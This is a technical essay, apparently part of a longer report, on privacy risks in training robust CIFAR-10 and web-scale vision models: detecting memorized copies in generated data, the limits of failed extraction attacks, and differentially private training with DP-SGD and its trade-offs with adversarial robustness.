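Generated images now supply much of the extra data for robust CIFAR-10 models. If the generator copies real photographs, the robust classifier trains on those copies even though the generated set is supposed to be synthetic. A generator that copied a photograph once in every 100,000 images would put about 1,000 copies into a set of 100 million.

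These copies are harder to deal with than the originals. They have no web address to match against an opt-out registry, and a request to delete Maria's portrait from the generator's training data would not cover them. If the developer publishes the set as synthetic, other people may use it without checking for personal data.

A nearest-neighbour check can find many of the copies. The developer computes a descriptor for every generated image and every picture the generator trained on, then finds the closest training picture for each generated one. A fixed cut-off on that distance works badly, because a generated patch of blue sky is close to every photograph of blue sky. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues dealt with this on CIFAR-10 by comparing the closest match with other close ones. A simple version of the idea is

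$$r(g) = \frac{d(g,\, x_{(1)})}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=2}^{k+1} d(g,\, x_{(j)})}$$

where *g* is the generated image, *x*₍₁₎ is the closest training picture, *x*₍₂₎ the next closest, and so on, and *d* is the distance between descriptors. Suppose a generated sky is 0.10 from its closest match and 0.11 from the next fifty on average. Its ratio is 0.91, which is unremarkable. A generated portrait that is 0.12 from Maria's and 0.60 from the next fifty has a ratio of 0.20 and is probably a copy.

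To choose the cut-off, the developer can run the same calculation on real photographs that the generator never trained on, after removing any that duplicate training pictures. The remaining photographs can't be copies, so their ratios show how low a value can go by chance. Someone should then look at the generated images below the cut-off, and the developer should delete any copies before training the classifier.

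The ratio can miss a generated copy of a picture that is repeated in the training set, even though repeated pictures are the ones a generator is most likely to reproduce. If the training set contains fifty copies of Maria's portrait, the next fifty matches are nearly all the same picture, so the ratio is close to 1 and the generated copy passes the check. The developer therefore has to count each group of duplicates as one picture before calculating the ratio.

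The check also needs the generator's training data, which is easy to get if the generator was trained on CIFAR-10. For a generator trained on LAION, the developer could start with the CLIP features that already exist for some LAION datasets, so that a privacy check doesn't itself require downloading billions of strangers' photographs. If the training data is secret, the check is impossible. Even where the check works, it finds only copies of photographs, so it would miss a new picture that shows Maria's face in a different pose.

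### How much a failed extraction proves

Kokhlikyan and colleagues observe that extraction attacks succeed on only a very small fraction of training data. This suggests that the risk to any one person is low, but a very small fraction of a large collection can still include many people. An attack that recovered one picture in a million would recover about 1,400 from a model trained on DataComp-1B.

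No practical test can rule out a very low rate of recoverable training pictures. Recovering none only sets an upper limit on the rate. If a developer tried 350,000 random training pictures, as many as Carlini, Hayes and colleagues tried, and recovered none, the share of recoverable pictures could still be as high as about 8.6 in a million, at 95% confidence. In a collection of 1.4 billion, that would be about 12,000 pictures, so the result could not show that the model meets the EDPB's standard for anonymity.

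That calculation also assumes a fixed attack, and a better attack can give a very different result. NegLS, a published defence against model inversion, had cut the attack success rate on a face classifier to 10.5%. Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss and made its steps larger, which raised the rate to 69.2% with the same model and image generator, so the model already contained information that the earlier attack had failed to recover.

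A developer who reports that extraction failed should say which attacks it ran, how much access to the model the attacks had, how many images it tried and how it chose them. It should also run the same attacks on a model known to leak training images, such as one deliberately trained with some images repeated hundreds of times. If the attacks also fail on that model, their failure on the real one is not evidence that its training images can't be extracted.

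## Training with differential privacy

Developers can train the model with differential privacy if their tests find leakage or if they need an assurance that no test can give. This puts a mathematical limit on how much any one training example can change the trained model. The limit applies to every picture and every attack, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Training this way reduces accuracy and is hard to combine with adversarial training.

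### Clip, add noise, keep count

Let *D* be a training set that contains Maria's portrait and *D′* the same set without it. A training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two sets that differ by one example and any group *S* of possible results,

$$P(A(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(A(D') \in S) + \delta$$

and the same is true with *D* and *D′* swapped. Leaving δ aside, at ε = 0.1 no result is more than about 11% likelier with the portrait than without it. At ε = 8 a result could be nearly 3,000 times likelier.

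δ allows for a small chance that this limit fails. It should be far below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. A procedure that published each training picture in full with probability 1/*N* would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/*N*, yet expose one picture on average.

The usual algorithm, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training in three ways:

1. **Clip.** The program draws a random batch and computes a separate gradient *gᵢ* for each picture. If a gradient is longer than a set limit *C*, the program shortens it to *C*.
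2. **Add noise.** It sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to *C*, enough to obscure any one picture's contribution.
3. **Track the total.** Every step uses up some privacy. A program called a privacy accountant adds up the cost, and the developer stops before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

For a batch of *B* pictures and a step size η, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B} \text{clip}_C(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right]$$

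Suppose most pictures have gradients of length 1, but Maria's portrait has a wrong pseudo-label and a gradient of length 50. In ordinary training, the portrait changes the weights fifty times as much as a typical picture does. Clipping with *C* = 1 shortens its gradient to length 1, so it has no more effect than the others, and the added noise makes it hard to tell whether the portrait was in the training data.

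### The limit on membership tests

The definition leads directly to a bound on membership inference. Let *S* be all the models that would make an attacker flag Maria's portrait. The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate and the one on the right is its false positive rate, so

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{FPR} + \delta$$

The table applies this at a false positive rate of 0.1% with a negligible δ. The last column assumes the attacker initially gave membership a 50% probability.

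| ε | Highest possible detection rate | Highest chance that a flagged picture is a member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 95% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 99.9% |

At ε = 8 the formula gives 298%, so the guarantee permits practically any detection rate. At ε = 1 the cap is lower than the rate LiRA reached on each of the three CIFAR-10 classifiers that Jebreel and Sánchez attacked, including the most regularized one. Regularization is a defence without a formal guarantee. Jebreel and Sánchez treat only ε of 1 or less as a meaningful budget.

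The bound limits what an attack can achieve in the worst case, and real attacks may achieve far less. Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, cite earlier work in which models with an ε as high as 100 withstood attacks in practice. Training at ε = 8 may therefore give real protection, but developers can only confirm this by testing the model, as they would any other.

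A claim of differential privacy means little without the value of ε. *Robust Privacy* (2026) used DP-SGD as a comparison in its experiments, with ε ranging from 3.25 million to 115 million. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee has no quantitative meaning at these values, and argues that smaller values often ruin accuracy.

### Private training on web pictures

Two teams, both involving researchers at Meta, have trained vision models on scraped pictures with differential privacy from the start. Yu, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) trained *ViP* on about 233 million pictures from LAION-400M, all that they could still download. The model learned by filling in hidden parts of each picture, a task they chose because its loss can be computed for one picture at a time, as clipping requires. CLIP-type training compares each picture with the other captions in the batch, so DP-SGD can't be applied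 to it directly. Training a private version of ΔCLIP would present the same problem.

Yu and colleagues first trained the network on about a million computer-generated textures, which contain no personal data. With a simple final layer added, this network scored 49.8% on ImageNet. Training it on 233 million web-scraped photographs with differential privacy, at ε = 8, raised the score to 55.7%, but the final layer was trained on ImageNet without privacy. When they instead fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet with differential privacy, the version that had seen the web photographs scored 50.3%, 1.4 points above the 48.9% of the version pretrained only on textures.

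Sander and colleagues got better results from the same source with DP-Cap, a model that learns to write captions. They also trained it on textures first, then on 233 million image-caption pairs after removing duplicates and blurring faces. With a final layer trained as in the first ViP test, DP-Cap scored 63.4% at ε = 8, compared with 77.5% for the same captioner trained without differential privacy. A larger version of DP-Cap reached 65.8%. The gap between the private and non-private models was wider when they had to name objects without any labeled examples: DP-Cap scored 7.8% and the non-private captioner 25.2%.

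*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reviews both models. No vision model at that scale seems to have followed them. Language models have received attention more recently. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) cites Google's VaultGemma, which the company calls the most capable language model trained with differential privacy.

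### Why the guarantee rewards collecting more

The noise in DP-SGD depends on the clipping limit, not on the number of pictures in the batch, so in a larger batch the useful parts of the gradients add up while the noise stays the same size. In a larger collection, each picture is also less likely to enter any given batch, so each step uses up less of the privacy budget.

Sander and colleagues estimate the length of the noise after averaging as roughly σ*C*√*d*/*B*, where σ is the noise multiplier, *C* is the clipping limit, *d* is the number of weights and *B* is the batch size. DP-Cap's standard image encoder has 86.6 million weights. With σ = 0.728 and a batch of 1.3 million, the noise in the encoder's weights is about 0.5% as long as the clipping limit. With a hundredth of the data and a hundredth of the batch size, ε stays the same, but the noise is about 52% as long as the limit.

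The effect on accuracy was large. The table shows DP-Cap's ImageNet accuracy when the final layer was trained on only ten labeled images per class.

| Web pictures | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 233 million | No privacy | 57.9% |
| 233 million | 8 | 31.8% |
| 233 million | 1 | 19.9% |
| 23 million | 8 | 13.3% |
| 2.3 million | 8 | 8.1% |

The model trained on the full set at ε = 1 was more accurate than the one trained on a tenth of it at ε = 8, a weaker privacy guarantee. A developer who wants a stronger guarantee without losing accuracy therefore has a good reason to scrape pictures of ten times as many people, which adds to the risk from collecting personal data.

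The incentive to collect more pictures is sometimes weaker. Yu and colleagues kept the batch size fixed and lowered the noise as the data grew. Increasing the data from 2 million pictures to 233 million raised ViP's score from 52.6% to 55.7%, so a developer might reasonably decide not to collect the other 231 million.

### Adding adversarial training

Adversarial training and DP-SGD are both slow, and combining them is slower still, because adversarial training attacks each image in several steps and DP-SGD then computes a separate gradient for each one. Even without attacks, training the largest DP-Cap model would take about 13 days on 128 graphics processors, down from 61 days before Sander and colleagues sped it up.

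The program must also keep each person's influence separate. An altered copy of Maria's portrait still contains her data, so treating it as a new example would count her twice. *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023) averages the gradients of a picture and all its altered copies before clipping, so the whole group counts as one example, with no extra privacy loss. Each attack must use only the picture itself and the current weights, which DP-SGD already protects. If it used other people's pictures, one person's data could affect several clipped gradients. Batch normalization, a common network component, causes the same problem because it rescales each picture's values using the rest of its batch.

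In robust self-training, removing one labeled image could change the pseudo-labels of many scraped ones. Private training in the final stage would therefore not protect the people in the labeled images unless the developer had also trained the labeling classifier privately.

Adversarial training and differentially private training both make learning harder, even when the privacy accounting is correct. In *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*, Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022) found that tighter clipping and a larger attack limit both make the loss change more sharply around the solution, which was associated with lower accuracy on new images. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy stayed at about 99% with adversarial training alone, but fell to 96.1% with private training alone (ε = 3.8) and to 94.4% with both. In their experiments, adversarial training also improved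 robust accuracy less when training was private, and the difference was larger on CIFAR-10 than on digits.

Researchers disagree about whether training with differential privacy makes a model easier to attack. Torp and colleagues list two studies that found it does and one that found private models can be robust. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound on the loss under attack that rises with the noise. This suggests that more noise makes a model easier to attack, but it does not prove that the loss itself rises.

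The dissenting study, *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022), argues that earlier researchers chose the step size and clipping limit for clean accuracy alone. In one of its CIFAR-10 experiments, changing only the step size lowered robust accuracy from 81.0% to 27.0% and raised clean accuracy from 89.5% to 92.7%, with the same privacy guarantee (ε = 2) in both cases.

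They also combined private and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, making changes of up to 2/255 during training:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 93.4% | 89.1% | 67.0% |
| ε = 8 | 91.7% | 86.1% | 57.8% |
| ε = 2 | 90.5% | 83.8% | 53.6% |

Privacy lowered clean accuracy by about three points at ε = 2 and robust accuracy by more than thirteen points at the larger limit. The robust scores look too high, however. Bu and Zhang trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet without privacy or adversarial training, yet their non-private model beat the 62.5% that Carmon and colleagues reached with half a million extra images. In a related test of the private models, a single-step attack reduced accuracy nearly as much as a twenty-step one, which is unusual for a deep network. This would fit an attack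 on the inputs to the last layer instead of on the pixels. A pixel attack on the whole network is needed before these figures can be relied on.

Bu and Zhang trained all the layers of their models on celebrity faces, without adversarial training. Under attacks of size 2/255, the models trained with differential privacy mostly kept between 0.5% and 2% accuracy. The non-private models did no better, so differential privacy did not cause the low accuracy, but it did not replace adversarial training either.

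Wu and colleagues measured certified accuracy, the share of pictures for which a statistical procedure confirms that no change within a given distance alters a correct answer. When they fine-tuned a network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, plain DP-SGD gave a certified accuracy of 3.3% at a small distance. Adding adversarial examples raised it to 44.3%, and adding random noise to the pictures raised it to 41.8% with much less computation. Both methods lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by only about two percentage points. The researchers therefore recommend random noise for private training, although it helps much less than adversarial training in models trained without privacy.

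### Calling a model private when only its last stage is

The CIFAR-10 results of Wu and of Bu and Zhang both started from networks pretrained on ImageNet without privacy protection. Such pretraining is the standard way to make private training accurate. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) argues that a model that has learned general features from public data needs to learn little from the sensitive data, and reports that several language models lost only modest accuracy when developers fine-tuned them privately.

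*Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) gives an example of how much pretraining without differential privacy can improve a private model's accuracy. The best private model trained on ImageNet alone classified about 39% of test images correctly at ε = 8, while one first trained on 4 billion web images without differential privacy reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

They object that the second model gives the people in those 4 billion images no protection. They describe Peter W., whose phone number the language model GPT-2 had memorized from the web. Suppose a company fine-tunes that model with a strong privacy guarantee and advertises it as privacy-preserving, and the model then completes Peter's number. The company can truthfully reply that its guarantee covered only the fine-tuning data. That is unlikely to satisfy Peter, because he published the number for a different purpose, which matters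 on Nissenbaum's account of privacy. He may also trust differential privacy less, even when a census office uses it properly.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the harm doesn't come only from whoever first put the information online, because a model can spread it much further. Someone who gathers scattered personal details and publishes them together likewise does harm, even if each was already public. They also doubt that it would be enough for developers to explain the guarantee better, since people already struggle to understand differential privacy when it covers all the data. Naming the dataset that ε applies to would at least correct a misleading label, though the pretraining pictures would remain exposed.

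They also question whether the accuracy gains would carry over to sensitive tasks. Every CIFAR-10 class appears in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has little left to learn from the "private" pictures. Tramèr and colleagues cite a later study that partly answers this concern. In that study, publicly pretrained models came close to the best non-private accuracy on chest X-rays after private fine-tuning, but they were not compared with a model trained privately from scratch.

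A developer can avoid the main objection by pretraining on images that don't show people. ViP and DP-Cap were pretrained on textures, then trained on the scraped photographs with differential privacy. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes a similar method for image generators, with pretraining on random synthetic images when no suitable public collection exists. Tramèr and colleagues also suggest using carefully curated data or data that people have explicitly agreed to share, but leave open whether either would work as well.

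### One picture is not one person

ViP and DP-Cap guarantee protection for each training example rather than each person. If Maria appears in *k* pictures, their combined guarantee weakens to *k*ε, and δ also grows. With three pictures and ε = 1, the maximum detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate rises from 0.27% to about 2%. With the forty different wedding photographs, the guarantee no longer provides a useful limit. Deduplication would not remove these photographs, and a guarantee for each person would again require identifying people across the whole collection.

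Even a guarantee for each person would cover only what the trained model reveals. Tramèr and colleagues point out that differential privacy does not control who sees the data during training. DP-SGD must process a person's portrait to compute the gradient it then clips, so even an ε of 0.1 does not reduce the risk of collecting that portrait.
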